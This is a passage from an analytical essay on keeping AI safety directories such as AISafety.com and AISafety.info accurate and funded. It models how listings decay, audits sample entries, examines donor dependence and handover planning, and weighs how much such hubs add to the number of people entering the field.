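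| Donation guide | Every three months, check for broken links. Every six months, review the whole guide |
| Jobs | Automatic updates from the 80,000 Hours job board |

The schedule comes to about 200 checks a year, not counting those marked "possibly", and 130 of them are for events and training. The media page and the Founder Toolkit aren't on the schedule because they came later.

Events need the most frequent checks because their application periods are short. Suppose a programme is announced on the day applications open and accepts them for 21 days. If the team checked every 30 days, it would miss about 30% of such programmes because they would open and close between checks, and if it checked every 90 days, it would miss 77%. Checking twice a week should find each one within about four days.

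A funder's status also changes often, and mistakes hurt applicants. *New AI Safety Funding newsletter* mentions that several people running projects had complained that application windows were hard to track. A reading list can go three months without an update, since a slightly old one still teaches people something.

### What the sweeps leave behind

Suppose that listings go wrong at a rate *r* per year, and that a sweep every *T* years repairs them all. A listing last checked *t* years ago is wrong with probability 1 − e^(−*rt*). Averaged over the time between two sweeps, the share of listings that are wrong is

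1 − (1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (*rT*)

For the map, I assume *r* = 0.2, which means that about 18% of correct listings become wrong within a year. This is a guess, because the rate has to cover closures, name changes and outdated descriptions as well as dead links, and so can't be determined from the web studies.

With 312 entries, sweeps every three months would leave about 8 wrong on average, and yearly sweeps about 29. If the sweeps stopped, about 141 entries would be wrong after three years. Halving the rate to 0.1 gives about 4 errors with three-monthly sweeps and 15 with yearly ones, while a rate of 0.3 gives about 11 and 42. The totals depend heavily on the guessed rate, but in each case yearly sweeps leave nearly four times as many errors as three-monthly ones.

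Funders' statuses change much faster. If a status lasts 60 days on average and the team checks every two weeks, about 11% of statuses will have changed since the last check. If the team checks every 90 days, the share is 48%, so a listing that says "applications open" is only slightly more likely to be right than wrong. The 60-day figure is also an assumption, and it is too short for funds that take applications all year.

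The same formula helps explain how far apart the intervals should be. When *rT* is small, the share wrong is about *rT*/2. Let *k* be the cost of checking one listing and *h* the harm that one wrong listing does in a year. The yearly cost per listing is then *k*/*T* for the checks plus *hrT*/2 for the errors, and the total is lowest when

*T* = √(2*k* / (*hr*))

The interval between checks should therefore be inversely proportional to the square root of the rate of change. A status that lasts 60 days changes about six times a year, or 30 times as fast as a map entry with *r* = 0.2, so it should be checked about 5.5 times as often. AISafety.com schedules these checks 6.5 times as often, which is close. This comparison treats errors on both pages as equally harmful.

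If a listing has a closing date, the website can automatically switch it to "closed" when that date passes. This would have fixed the three expired entries on the funding page.

### Ten entries from the map

A small audit of the 25 March 2026 copy of the map suggests that a sweep can miss errors, although the formula assumes it finds them all. I compared ten entries with other records, a few from the organisations themselves and most from third parties. One third party was Longterm Wiki, an online encyclopedia, written by language models, about AI and the long-term future. Its page *All Source Checks* lists facts that have been compared with outside sources. Agreement with a second record is weaker evidence than a fresh check of the organisation's own website, and I chose only entries for which I had a second record, so the result isn't an error rate for the whole map.

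| Entry | On the map | Other evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | New name, with the old one noted | Other funding guides use the new name | Matches |
| UK AI Security Institute | New name | Longterm Wiki still had "AI Safety Institute" in February 2026 | Map is more current |
| Center for AI Standards and Innovation | New name, with the old one noted | Longterm Wiki still had "US AI Safety Institute" in February 2026 | Map is more current |
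| MATS | Name without "SERI" | The programme had dropped "SERI" by May 2023 | Matches |
| AI Safety Support | Now mainly the home of "Lots of Links" | That page had its last update in December 2024 | Matches |
| ILINA | African-led programme for research, talent and policy | Its document for applicants covers the same work | Matches |
| AI Safety Events & Training | Weekly newsletter | Four issues from 21 May to 12 June 2026 | Matches |
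| Science of Trustworthy AI | Funder for the Schmidts' scientific philanthropy | AISafety.com's own funding page has it as one programme of Schmidt Sciences | Name and description don't match |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | Second largest funder in AI safety | A July 2026 bulletin puts Longview Philanthropy's 2025 giving higher | Doubtful |
| Centre for the Governance of AI | Research group "at Oxford" | Longterm Wiki confirms that it has its own company registration | Unclear |

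The audit found no closure, merger or new name that the map had missed, and those are the errors most likely to waste a newcomer's time. All three possible problems are in the descriptions. Somebody seems to have changed the name of the Schmidt entry from the funder to the programme without updating the description. "At Oxford" may mean the city, but a reader could easily think it means the university.

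A link checker would not flag any of these. A person reviewing the listings could miss them too if they checked only whether each organisation still existed.

Incomplete sweeps matter a lot over time, because errors that survive one sweep are still there when new ones arrive. If each sweep finds a share *p* of the errors, the share still wrong just after a sweep settles at

(1 − *p*)(1 − e^(−*rT*)) / (1 − (1 − *p*)e^(−*rT*))

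With *r* = 0.2, quarterly sweeps that find only half the errors would leave about 22 entries wrong on average instead of 8. Getting back down to 8 would take monthly sweeps of the same quality. I would rather the team read each description properly four times a year than skim it twelve times.

### How much a last-updated stamp is worth

AISafety.com's pages show when they were last updated. These dates used to be so hard to find that one LessWrong reader was about to suggest adding them before noticing one by accident. Robertson moved them to just below each page's title.

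The homepage shows when ten of the site's pages were last updated. In a copy of *Find your place in the AI safety ecosystem* from 28 March 2026, nine were listed as updated within about the previous two weeks, which fits the schedule. The donation guide was last updated nine months earlier, although the team had planned to review it every six months. In a copy of the homepage from 2 May, the guide was listed as updated a week earlier. The update time for events hadn't loaded in that copy, and the other eight pages had been updated less than a week before.

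An old stamp doesn't prove that the team missed a check. A copy of *Funding* stored on 25 April is stamped 19 March, 37 days earlier, and the schedule called for at least two status checks in between. The team may have skipped them, or it may have checked and found nothing to change. The copy may also be a preview of the site, and previews can hold old data.

A recent update date doesn't prove that the listings are correct either. The homepage copy from 2 May shows that the funding page was updated three days earlier, but a preview of the funding page from that same day still listed the three expired funders as open. Correcting one typo may be enough to renew the date for all 65 entries.

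A date on each listing would be more useful. In Failure First's directory of AI safety organisations, the entry *AI Safety Map (AISafety.com)* has a "Last Verified" date of 22 March 2026 and separate confidence ratings for the data and for whether the entry belongs there. But a date doesn't help much if the listing was poorly checked. The same entry has a "High" rating for its data and gives the founding year as 2022, although the first version of the map came out in April 2023.

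I would add the date of the last check to each funder, event and programme. For other listings, such as podcasts, I would keep one date per page, because newcomers rarely need to know when each one was last checked.

### Asking readers and owners

Forms let readers report errors between sweeps. The first version of the map was backed by a public spreadsheet, and its makers asked for corrections in *AISafety.world is a map of the AIS ecosystem*. The current site has forms for both corrections and new listings.

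Forms work best for missing entries, because the founder of a new group has a good reason to fill one in. A visitor who finds a dead link has much less reason to report it and will often leave. Even people who report a problem may not help solve it. After the launch of the communities map, one reader saw only an error message and told the team. Robertson suspected a browser extension, and the reader thought it might be the Brave browser but had no time to investigate.

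Asking owners is better for facts that only they know, such as whether a volunteer project still needs a programmer. Silence is hard to interpret, because an organiser who doesn't reply may have closed the group or may be in the middle of exams. Two unanswered messages a few weeks apart seem enough to mark a group as "unconfirmed", but I wouldn't delete the listing yet, because a newcomer can still try writing to the group.

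When a project has definitely ended, the map's maintainers move it to an area for discontinued projects, which *Map of AI Safety v2* calls a "graveyard". This is more helpful than deleting it, because someone who finds a closed fellowship recommended in an old blog post can learn that it has ended instead of searching for an application form. Readers are also less likely to suggest the project again. But somebody must first find out that the project has ended, and small projects often stop without an announcement.

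Corrections also don't reach copies on other websites. Granted AI, a site for finding grants, has a page that repeats AISafety.com's list of funders, including a closing date of 22 April 2026 for the Survival and Flourishing Fund. The page also includes the confirmation message from AISafety.com's form. Granted AI describes the text as coming from the "official opportunity page", so readers may not realize that it was copied from a directory.

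### Archived copies

Archived copies can replace some dead pages. Internet Archive staff looked up Pew's general sample in the Wayback Machine, their collection of saved web pages, and found copies of about half of the dead pages. They didn't check whether each copy was complete, and they note that logins, blocks on automated visitors and heavy use of scripts can all prevent a good copy.

Wikipedia has automated much of this work. Since 2015, according to *MegaWika 2* (2025), bots have saved copies of the sources that Wikipedia articles link to, and another bot replaces bad links with archived versions. The bots can't save every page, and the one that saves new sources checks only edits, so it can miss links that were already in an article.

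In an AI safety directory, an archived copy is a good replacement for a missing syllabus or essay, but not for the application page of a funder that has closed. Before using an archived copy, the maintainer should look for a new address. *Investigating the Change of Web Pages' Titles Over Time* describes a study in which between 23% and 53% of the addresses in computer science papers no longer worked, but a partly manual search cut the inaccessible share to 3%.

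### Automatic checks at Longterm Wiki

Longterm Wiki is the most ambitious attempt in this field to automate upkeep. Its creator calls it experimental, says that adding a basic page costs about $3 to $6, and warns that a percentage or grade without a citation may be the language model's guess.

The wiki has its own update schedule, with intervals from a week to three months depending on the page. Even with software, updates can fall behind if nobody runs it or pays for it. In a copy of the wiki's update queue from February 2026, more than 60 pages were overdue. The pages on the Center for AI Safety and the Alignment Research Center were due every 21 days but had gone 51 days without an update. One page due every month hadn't been updated for a year.

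The intervals were poorly judged. The page on the defunct Future of Humanity Institute was due for an update every three weeks, twice as often as the pages on the Long-Term Future Fund and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which still give out money.

A separate system checks the wiki's facts. It compares each record, such as an organisation's income or founding date, with one or more outside sources. These are the results on two dates:

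| | Late March 2026 | 18 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Records checked | 12,302 | 10,239 |
| Confirmed | 8,618 (70%) | 7,562 (74%) |
| With issues | 2,454 (20%) | 1,363 (13%) |
| Of these, contradicted by a source | 384 | 141 |
| Of these, outdated | 23 | 28 |
| Impossible to verify | 1,230 (10%) | 1,314 (13%) |
| Of these, with a dead link | 38 | 265 |

Longterm Wiki reported an accuracy rate of 95% in March and 98% in May. That rate is the number of confirmed records divided by the number that were confirmed, contradicted or outdated. It excludes records that the system could only partly confirm or couldn't verify, about 2,500 in May. The system fully confirmed 74% of all records.

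Some of the fall in contradicted records may have come from bad records being removed rather than corrected, since the wiki had about 2,000 fewer records in May. The rise in dead links is even harder to interpret. More than 200 sources are very unlikely to have disappeared in under two months. A stricter checker, a different set of records, or websites that had started blocking the checker are all more likely explanations.

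A more basic limit is that the system only tests whether a record agrees with its source, which may be out of date. If a programme's website still advertises last year's dates, the check will confirm them, whereas emailing the organiser might reveal the error.

For AISafety.com, I would use software to find suspicious listings and leave the changes to a person. A program could try every link each week, and a language model could compare each organisation's page with the directory's description and quote any sentence that seems to conflict. If the model wrongly flagged 5% of correct listings, a run through the map would produce about 15 false alarms, which would take half an hour to dismiss at two minutes each. The maintainer could spend the rest of the sweep on questions that a person has to settle by writing to somebody.

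## Staffing and paying for a hub

At AISafety.com, two paid people do this checking, one of them part-time. A preview copy of *About us* from 25 April 2026 lists 1.25 salaried employees, more than 30 volunteers and about $100,000 a year from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. These figures may not be final, because one biography in that copy was still placeholder text.

The $100,000 covers salaries and costs such as website hosting, so with 1.25 full-time posts, a full-time salary can be at most $80,000 a year before tax. At 40 hours a week for a full-time post, the staff work 50 hours a week in total, or about four hours for each of the site's twelve pages. In the same hours, they also have to handle the newsletters, readers' messages and applications for next year's funding.

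### The people behind AISafety.com

The site belongs to Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), which plex founded and now advises. Robertson leads AED and manages the site. He closed his video agency in 2023 after the release of GPT-4 impressed and then alarmed him. Elverlin leads the project and maintains the back end, and Melissa Samworth designs the pages and builds the front end.

The 2024 launch post, *AISafety.com*, credits Elverlin as "Project owner and funder", so he paid at least some of the early costs himself.

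Volunteers usually join for a single project in development, design or user research. Once a year, some of them meet the core team for a long weekend of work. *AISafety.com Hackathon 2026* (2026) announced this year's meeting for 17–20 September at CEEALAR, a residence in Blackpool also known as the EA Hotel, with free accommodation and meals. Participants would form small teams on the first day and choose their own projects, with time each day for games and beach walks.

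The call was for product managers, designers, project managers, developers, subject experts and people who could publicise the site, but not for anyone to check listings. This division of labour seems sensible, because four days is long enough to redesign a page, but someone has to look for new events twice a week all year.

### One donor behind both sites

The fund's records only partly support the $100,000 figure. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists $91,000 for AED, paid through Ashgro, its fiscal sponsor. The grant covers all of AED's work, including an online course and a list of reserved web domains, so some of it may go to other projects. The 2024 list includes no grant to AED. The "annual" funding seems to consist of one published grant so far, perhaps supplemented by other sources.

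The fund mainly distributes the money of Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and he has paid for much of AISafety.info too. These are the published awards from him to the two projects:

| Round | AISafety.info | AED |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $99,000, and probably another $97,000 | None listed |
| 2024 | $60,000 | None listed |
| 2025 | None listed | $91,000 |

The 2023 awards came through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process in which Tallinn was the largest funder. Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) lists the second award as "Miles AI Safety Info" without giving its purpose, so it could be for other work by Rob Miles.

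Applicants to the Survival and Flourishing Fund can receive a speculation grant, an early award made before the main round. If the main round recommends more, the fund pays the difference. If it recommends less, the applicant keeps the early award and gets nothing further. The fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists a $60,000 speculation grant for AISafety.info and a main-round recommendation of $47,000, so the main round added nothing to the early award.

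In the main round, each evaluator estimates how much good each applicant would do with extra money. They discuss and revise their estimates, and Tallinn decides how far to defer to each evaluator. Software turns these inputs into a list of grant amounts, which he can still adjust. According to the fund, the system generally favours projects that excite at least one evaluator, not only those that excite them all.

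This can help a small hub, which needs only one enthusiastic evaluator, but that evaluator may not be on the panel the next year. The Survival and Flourishing Fund named none of its 2024 main-track evaluators again in 2025. A hub could therefore lose its income because the panel changed, even if its listings were as good as before. The fund plans to announce its 2026 recommendations, worth $20–40 million in total, this autumn. If AED has applied again, it may soon find out whether it can keep its paid staff.

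Relying on one funder also creates a conflict of interest for a directory of funders. The team says that it bases decisions only on expected impact and that this has matched its funders' goals. There is no sign that the fund influences the listings. But the map describes the fund as the second largest in AI safety, which is doubtful, and that entry should include a sentence telling visitors that the fund pays for the site.

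### The appeal to keep Stampy alive

Rob Miles founded AISafety.info, which AED counts among its key projects, although the site's team raises money separately. The site also uses Ashgro as its legal host. According to the team's 2023 appeal on Manifund, its early grants were about $46,000 from one funder and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund, both for writing fellowships. Lightspeed had offered $75,000 for another fellowship but had not accepted a larger application to fund a team of developers, who were building the site in their spare time.

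Stampy's AI Safety Info later ran short of money. *Keep Stampy Alive*, its donation appeal, opens with "Stampy is about to die" and says the team had cut spending from the usual $12,000 or so a month to $6,000 by keeping only a skeleton crew.

If the second 2023 award was for the site, the awards in the table would have lasted about 21 months at the usual rate, from late 2023 to the summer of 2025. They would have run out just before a round in which the project got nothing. This rough estimate ignores other income, but it fits the timing of the appeal, which was already running in February 2026.

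The goal was $40,000. This is how long that sum, and the sum raised by May, would last:

| | At $12,000 a month | At $6,000 a month |
|---|---|---|
| Goal of $40,000 | 3.3 months | 6.7 months |
| $395 raised | 1 day | 2 days |

In its appeal, the team promises donors "3-4 months of runway", so it evidently planned to return to its usual spending. A donor who mainly wanted to keep the existing answers correct might have preferred to fund the smaller team for nearly seven months.

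On 15 February 2026 the donation page of Stampy's AI Safety Info showed $375 from five supporters. By 17 May the total had risen to $395. The counter includes only gifts to that appeal, so it would not show a large donation made directly to Ashgro. The homepage still had invitations to write and donate in March, so the project had lasted at least the first month. Nobody seems to have announced since then whether it found other money or closed.

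AISafety.info's usual budget is $144,000 a year, which is higher than AISafety.com's. The money pays for writers and editors, a chatbot and videos, while AISafety.com's budget mostly pays for looking up information. The two sites share a donor, a legal host and an early organiser, plex, so a serious problem with any of these could affect both. Sending newcomers from one site to the other helps them but doesn't give either site a backup.

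### A bounty and a personal database

The first version of the field map had much less money behind it. Nonlinear, the organisation behind the funding network of the same name, offered a bounty, a payment for whoever completed a set task. Hamish, who posts as Hamish Doodles, drew the map and collected the entries. When a reader asked under the announcement how the project would pay for itself in future, Hamish replied that the bounty had covered the work so far and that he was "unaware of any future plans".

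The bounty produced a map that people liked and used, but the contract effectively ended just as the entries began to go out of date. The map survived because AED took it over, which it could do because its team was already keeping similar lists.

AI Watch, Issa Rice's database of who works where in AI safety and on what dates, has almost no visible organisation behind it. It has lasted more than eight years, longer than AI Safety Support did as an organisation with staff. Rice opened AI Watch's public code repository in October 2017, and the latest changes there date from 30 January 2026, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software.

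All the data and code are in the public domain, and the data sits in text files that anyone can copy. If Rice stopped tomorrow, a programmer could have a duplicate running the same day. Adding a person to the database is harder. A contributor has to find the exact dates, often from old copies of a team page, type them into a file in the right format, reload the database to check for mistakes, and upload the file with a series of typed commands. According to the instructions, the database will ignore a new file unless the contributor also adds its name to a separate script.

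The database can catch errors that would usually go unnoticed in a spreadsheet. One query finds people who seem to hold two current posts at the same organisation, often because nobody recorded the end of the first. Another compares the date of an organisation's last major update with the dates of its staff records. If many records are newer, somebody has changed the data but forgotten to change the organisation's update date.

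The repository had 138 open issues in January. Contributors use issues to list data to add as well as to report bugs, but this is still a long queue for a project that depends so much on one person.

### How each arrangement fails

Volunteers cost nothing but can leave at any time. Salaries keep people until the grant ends, when all the paid staff may have to leave at once. AISafety.com pays people to do the weekly checks and uses volunteers for work that has an end, which seems right to me. But its 1.25 posts leave little cover. If the full-time employee is ill for two months, the part-time one has about ten hours a week to do everything.

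AI Safety Support shut down after running out of funds while waiting for a decision from the Long-Term Future Fund. JJ Hepburn, who ran it, confirmed this in the discussion of *Shutting down AI Safety Support*, and also confirmed that he was burnt out. By then he didn't want more money, because he couldn't face running the project until the next application. He moved on to Ashgro, which now handles grants for both hubs.

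Hepburn's account also complicates the usual advice to find several funders, because one of his two possible funders was waiting for the other. He had been talking to an individual who could have paid for a whole year, but that person hesitated because the Long-Term Future Fund hadn't decided, and assumed the fund had found some problem. A few days after announcing the closure, Hepburn learned that the fund was just low on money.

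Applying to many funders may not secure funding. *Arkose is closing* reports that Arkose, which offered calls to professionals interested in AI safety, applied to all the major funders of this kind of work and several minor ones. It got little or no feedback and shut down. Funders that share advice, priorities or donors can all turn a project down for the same reason.

In 2025, the Survival and Flourishing Fund introduced matching pledges to broaden its grantees' sources of income. A grantee receives the pledged money only as other donors give, and applicants who accepted these terms got a boost in their evaluations. AI Safety Camp took $110,000 of its $200,000 this way, but AED's grant had no matching part. I can see why a hub might refuse, because raising the outside money could be hard. If AED had taken $30,000 as a one-to-one match, it would have had to raise another $30,000 from other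 donors, whereas AISafety.info's appeal raised $395.

A hub's domain can be owned by a person or an institution. Elverlin bought AISafety.com in 2017 and held it until a team was ready, which a committee probably wouldn't have done. AED's list of reserved domains does the same for future projects. But if a domain is registered in one person's name, an expired bank card or an accident can take every page offline and let a stranger buy the address. AI Watch has this weakness too, because its address is part of Rice's personal website. An organisation can outlast its founder, though it can also close or fall out with the team. The safest arrangement is probably for the fiscal sponsor to own the domain and promise in writing to transfer it if the team moves to another sponsor.

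A spreadsheet suits a new directory because anyone can correct a row and download the whole table, but it becomes awkward when visitors want to filter by cost or deadline. Custom code can handle filtering but needs a programmer for repairs, and AISafety.info's experience with Lightspeed suggests that programmers are hard to fund. I would keep the data in a form that non-programmers can edit and use code only to display it. AISafety.info's editors already write its answers in Google Docs, so the text would still be there if the website broke.

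### Why upkeep is harder to fund

These cases suggest that money for building is easier to get than money for maintenance. The map had a bounty but no budget for its second year. AISafety.info's first grants paid people to improve and add answers for a fixed period. Even *Keep Stampy Alive* mostly offers donors new things: a better chatbot, more videos, translations, outreach summits and more articles. It doesn't mention checking the hundreds of answers already on the site.

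Building a hub is probably easier to fund than maintaining one because a funder can see what a building grant bought. After a year of good upkeep, the site looks much as it did before, so to judge the grant the funder would need to know how many errors the team had prevented. Maintenance also has no natural end, so a funder who makes one grant can expect to be asked for another.

The evidence is thin, because it covers only a few projects and doesn't include a list of rejected proposals. AED's $91,000 grant is also a counterexample, because it is for general support and the team can spend it on sweeps. A maintainer applying for such a grant could make the work more visible by reporting how many listings each sweep checked and corrected. A team needs these numbers anyway to know whether it sweeps often enough.

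### A handover checklist

When AI Safety Support closed, the AI Alignment Slack was still running and still needed somebody to take ownership of it. Finding that person is easier before a closure than after one. A hub's team can prepare the following in a day or two and review it once a year:

- Domain: who owns the registration, when it expires, and which two people can log in. Pay for several years ahead. Include the old addresses that redirect to the site, since other people's lists still use them.
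- Data export: a monthly copy of every table in a plain format such as CSV, stored where an outsider can download it, with a licence that permits reuse. The copy should include discontinued entries and the date of each check. Contact details that people gave in private belong in a separate file.
- Accounts: a list of the services for hosting, code, the database, forms, email and newsletters, with the cost of each and whose card pays. Every account needs a second owner. The newsletter matters most, because a new team can rebuild a page from an export but can't easily win back subscribers.
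- Schedule: the published intervals, plus what a sweep involves in practice. A successor needs to know which organisers answer email, which websites block link checkers, and when somebody last completed each sweep.
- Named successor: a person who has agreed to take over and has already done one full sweep alone, ideally while the usual maintainer was on holiday. "The community" doesn't count.

The team should also decide in advance what bank balance will trigger the handover. Three months of spending seems reasonable, which is about $25,000 for AISafety.com and $18,000 for AISafety.info at its reduced rate. If there is no successor when the balance falls that low, the last paid work should be to check the listings once more, export them publicly, and put a dated notice at the top of every page saying that nobody is checking them any more.

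## Judging whether a hub helps

A funder asked to pay for another year of sweeps will want to know whether the site brings anyone into AI safety. Showing that it does takes five steps:

1. People visit the site.
2. They find something there that they didn't know about.
3. They apply for it.
4. They get in.
5. They wouldn't have got there otherwise.

Someone who passes all five steps is a counterfactual entrant, a person who would not have entered the field without the site. There is some evidence for the first two steps and very little for the third. Programmes count their own admissions carefully, but nobody seems to have measured the fifth step for a website.

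### Visits and discoveries

In 2023 a reader asked the AISafety.info team how many people visited the site each month and how many of them ended up wanting to get involved. One reply put traffic at about 20,000 unique visitors a month across the site's addresses and another called it "pretty low", but neither answered the second question.

No newer figure for AISafety.info seems to be public. For AISafety.com, the web analytics company Similarweb estimated 38,800 visits in October 2025, just before the new homepage launched. Its estimate for LessWrong was 1.8 million. These are outside estimates of visits, not people, so someone who checks the events page every week counts four times in a month. The team presumably has better figures of its own and could easily publish them.

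The best evidence for the second step is the AISafety.com team's interviews with regular users, who often liked the pages they hadn't known about. But people tend to be polite when a website's makers ask for their opinion, and someone who finds a page useful in an interview may never apply for anything on it. Repeating the interviews with users of the new homepage would show whether the redesign helped people find those pages.

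An older survey suggests that people needed help finding existing resources. In early 2021, AI Safety Support asked people interested in the field what would help them. Linsefors, who worked on the survey, later said from memory, in a comment on *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, that a substantial share had wanted help that already existed. She estimated the share at 20% to 70%, a range too wide to use in calculations. She also estimated that half the respondents came from Rob Miles's audience, who may have been newer to the field than most.

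AI Safety Support's *AI Safety Career Bottlenecks Survey Responses Responses*, which replies to wishes from a survey, gives a better idea of what a directory can do. One person wanted a searchable, frequently updated database of AI safety papers, and the reply pointed to two that came close. Others wanted a reading list or an online course with quizzes, and got links. But people also wished for job security, or for not needing a day job, and the advice to them was to earn money in another field first.

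Some interested people know very little about the field. *Learnings from a ‘viral’ Linkedin post* describes calls in 2026 with people from outside AI safety who hadn't yet found a way in. The author had expected to discuss programmes and introductions, but many calls turned into basic explanations of what AI safety is. A directory could have helped some of these people afterwards, if they had known it existed.

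People who know the field send others to AISafety.com. After the redesign, one commenter felt "significantly more comfortable" referring professionals to it. Ben and Severin, who compiled a list of AI safety outreach groups to join, sent readers to the site's communities page and map for everything else. These referrals are a good sign that the listings are accurate, since the people making them would notice obvious mistakes. However, they don't show what happened to anyone who followed the advice.

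### How people hear of a programme

The simplest way to find out whether a website leads people to apply to a programme is to ask applicants where they heard of the programme. Nobody seems to have published a survey from 2025 or 2026 that gives the share of people entering AI safety through a website, a friend, a course or a local group.

The nearest substitute comes from the effective altruism movement, which overlaps with AI safety. A recent survey asked members where they had first heard of the movement, allowing one answer. Personal contacts came first with 17.9%, followed by 80,000 Hours with 15.8%. This shows that an organisation with a large website can introduce nearly as many people as personal contacts do. But 80,000 Hours also has a podcast and gives career advice, so its website may not account for the whole 15.8%. Hearing of a movement is also different from finding a course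 with a deadline.

In another study of the same movement, the answer depended heavily on how the researcher counted. About 36% of first exposures involved another person in some way, but the share was about ten percentage points lower when the researcher credited only friends who had contributed a lot to the experience. Anyone surveying AI safety applicants would have the same difficulty deciding whether to credit AISafety.com or the friend who sent the link.

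*2/3 Aussie and NZ AI safety folk often or sometimes feel* reports a survey of 37 people in Australia and New Zealand, 20 of whom hoped to work in AI safety and 17 of whom already did. Among the things that had held them back, a lack of local, well-paying jobs scored 3.11 and a lack of mentorship 3.03, followed by confusion about how much they needed to learn. A good directory might help with the confusion, but not with the lack of jobs or mentorship.

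Programmes are in the best position to ask applicants how they found the programme, and some do, though not always in a way that would count referrals from a directory. The form *AI Safety Fellowship Application* lists email, a digital poster, a friend, Discord, a class, tabling, flyers and "Other" as possible answers. Anyone who came from AISafety.com would have to tick "Other", as would anyone who saw the programme on a job board.

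ARENA received 571 applications for its course of May and June 2026, up from about 370 for the previous one. It had advertised on the 80,000 Hours job board, in established AI safety channels and on its own mailing list. A better directory could have contributed to the rise, but so could a larger mailing list or growing general interest in AI, and we can't tell from the totals how much each contributed.

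### Who would have got there anyway

The evidence on admissions is much better. For example, MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* breaks down its selection process by stage and research track. But it is hard to know what would have happened to the same people without the programme, or without the website that led them to it.

In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Thomas-Walters, an evaluation specialist new to AI safety, audited 17 programmes, including MATS, ARENA, SPAR and BlueDot Impact. None had published a comparison between its participants and similar people who didn't take part, and only two gave the response rate for the survey behind their results. ML4Good, which wasn't among the 17, published its own assessment soon afterwards, with a response rate but no comparison group.

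This is discouraging for anyone hoping to evaluate a hub. Staff at a training programme know their participants' names, spend weeks with them and can follow their careers, whereas a website's visitors are anonymous and may stay for two minutes.

ARENA's results show why the comparison matters. By the end of the 2026 course, six of its 26 participants had full-time AI safety jobs starting within four months. ARENA states that all six had their offers before the course began. Without that detail, a reader could easily have credited the course with those jobs.

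Asking participants for their own view helps a little. When MATS surveyed its alumni, 78% thought their publication "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without the programme. But "possibly" is vague, and people who enjoyed a programme may overestimate its effect on them. Thomas-Walters also notes that 30% of MATS alumni said they would have taken part without a stipend, and people that determined would often have found another route.

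The same problem is worse for a directory. An engineer who finds ARENA on AISafety.com is already looking for courses and might have seen it on the 80,000 Hours job board a week later. In that case, the site would have saved the engineer a week, which has some value, but wouldn't have added a person to the field.

Thomas-Walters adds the condition that nobody equally good would otherwise have taken the same job. Suppose AISafety.com leads someone to a job they would never have heard of, but the employer would otherwise have hired an almost identical candidate. The site has then changed that person's career but contributed very little to AI safety.

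### What one entrant might cost

The following example uses invented rates and a budget of $100,000 a year, which is close to AISafety.com's own. The second version halves the last two rates.

| Step | First version | People | Second version | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visit in a year | – | 100,000 | – | 100,000 |
| Follow a link | 10% | 10,000 | 10% | 10,000 |
| Apply | 5% | 500 | 5% | 500 |
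| Get in | 10% | 50 | 5% | 25 |
| Wouldn't have got there otherwise | 10% | 5 | 5% | 1.25 |
| **Cost per counterfactual entrant** | | **$20,000** | | **$80,000** |

Both versions look plausible, and the second costs four times as much per person. The second is probably more realistic about admissions, since ARENA made offers to about 5% of its applicants.

The team can count visitors and clicks, and programmes can count applications and offers, but nobody has measured the share of entrants who wouldn't have got in without the hub. The result depends almost entirely on that share. If 25 people got in, a share of 50% would mean $8,000 per additional entrant, while a share of 1% would mean $400,000. A funder could reasonably be happy to pay the first figure but not the second. Neither figure includes the cost of training, which was about $20,500 per fellow at the Cape Town fellowship.

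Counting entrants could also undervalue the site. One commenter on the audit, who had worked with ML4Good, thought that the best three participants in a group of 15 often achieved more than the other 12 combined. If that is right, a hub could justify several years of funding by bringing in one exceptional researcher. Thomas-Walters replied to a similar point that the most impressive applicants are also the most likely to find their own way in. This seems even more true of people who only needed a link.

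Saving time is a smaller benefit but easier to believe in. In the example, 10,000 people follow a link, at a cost of $10 each. If the site saved each of them an hour of searching, and their time was worth $10 an hour, the time saved would be worth as much as the site cost, even if nobody entered the field because of it. That would be a good reason to keep the directories accurate, though a fund concerned with human extinction probably pays for them for other reasons.

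### Whether a better directory only lengthens the queue

All of this assumes that AI safety needs more applicants. Many people who run programmes or hire for the field think it is short of mentors and positions instead. If they are right, a better directory would mostly lead to more rejected applications.

The evidence for this is fairly strong. In late 2025 MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders. They described a shortage of senior researchers who could supervise junior ones, which led organisations to hire only people who needed very little supervision. MATS calls this a synthesis of impressions and not a quantitative study, but application numbers point the same way:

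- Żurek (2026), in *Talent Constraints in AI Safety*, reports that many research fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Even so, she expects 2,000 to 2,500 people to complete fellowships in 2026.
- The Lateral Workshop, a three-day programme for experienced professionals, had more than 700 applications for its first round. According to Jacob, in *Lateral Workshop applications*, the organisers expanded it and still turned away some of the best candidates for lack of space.
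- One organisation received 670 applications for a single post, as *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next* reports from interviews with candidates and employers. A hiring manager routinely saw at least 20 people per round who looked qualified to go further.

For that hiring manager, a twenty-first good candidate would have been worth almost nothing. The extra candidate also spends time applying. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (yeedrag, 2025) records nine hours spent on a successful application to SPAR, eight of them before the interview. If the 541 people who received no offer from ARENA had each spent eight hours applying, the total would be about 4,300 hours, or more than two years of full-time work.

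The number of mentors isn't fixed, however. MATS's *Summer 2025* lists 57 mentors for 98 fellows and says 115 people had applied to be mentors. A year later, MATS's *Summer 2026* lists 100 mentors for 120 fellows. Plenty of people are evidently willing to mentor. Ryan Kidd of MATS, replying to the audit, said that strong mentors seem to be much rarer than strong fellows, so the shortage may be mainly of strong mentors. Paid posts are harder to expand. AI Safety Camp told donors that the field's bottlenecks had moved to salary funding and the management of organisations.

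The best reply to the objection is that applicants are badly distributed across projects. In SPAR's autumn 2025 round, the most popular project had 249 applications and the least popular had five. SPAR now labels projects with fewer applicants and lets people filter for them. It also reports that 13% of people who applied to one or two projects got in, compared with 20% of those who applied to three to five. Some of that difference must come from keener applicants applying to more projects.

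Directing people to projects with fewer applicants can improve the match, because a mentor with five applicants has very little choice, but it doesn't create places if every project would have filled up anyway. Żurek found that many technical fellowships, and at least a few in governance, accept fewer people than they have room for, so an extra suitable applicant to one of those means another person is trained.

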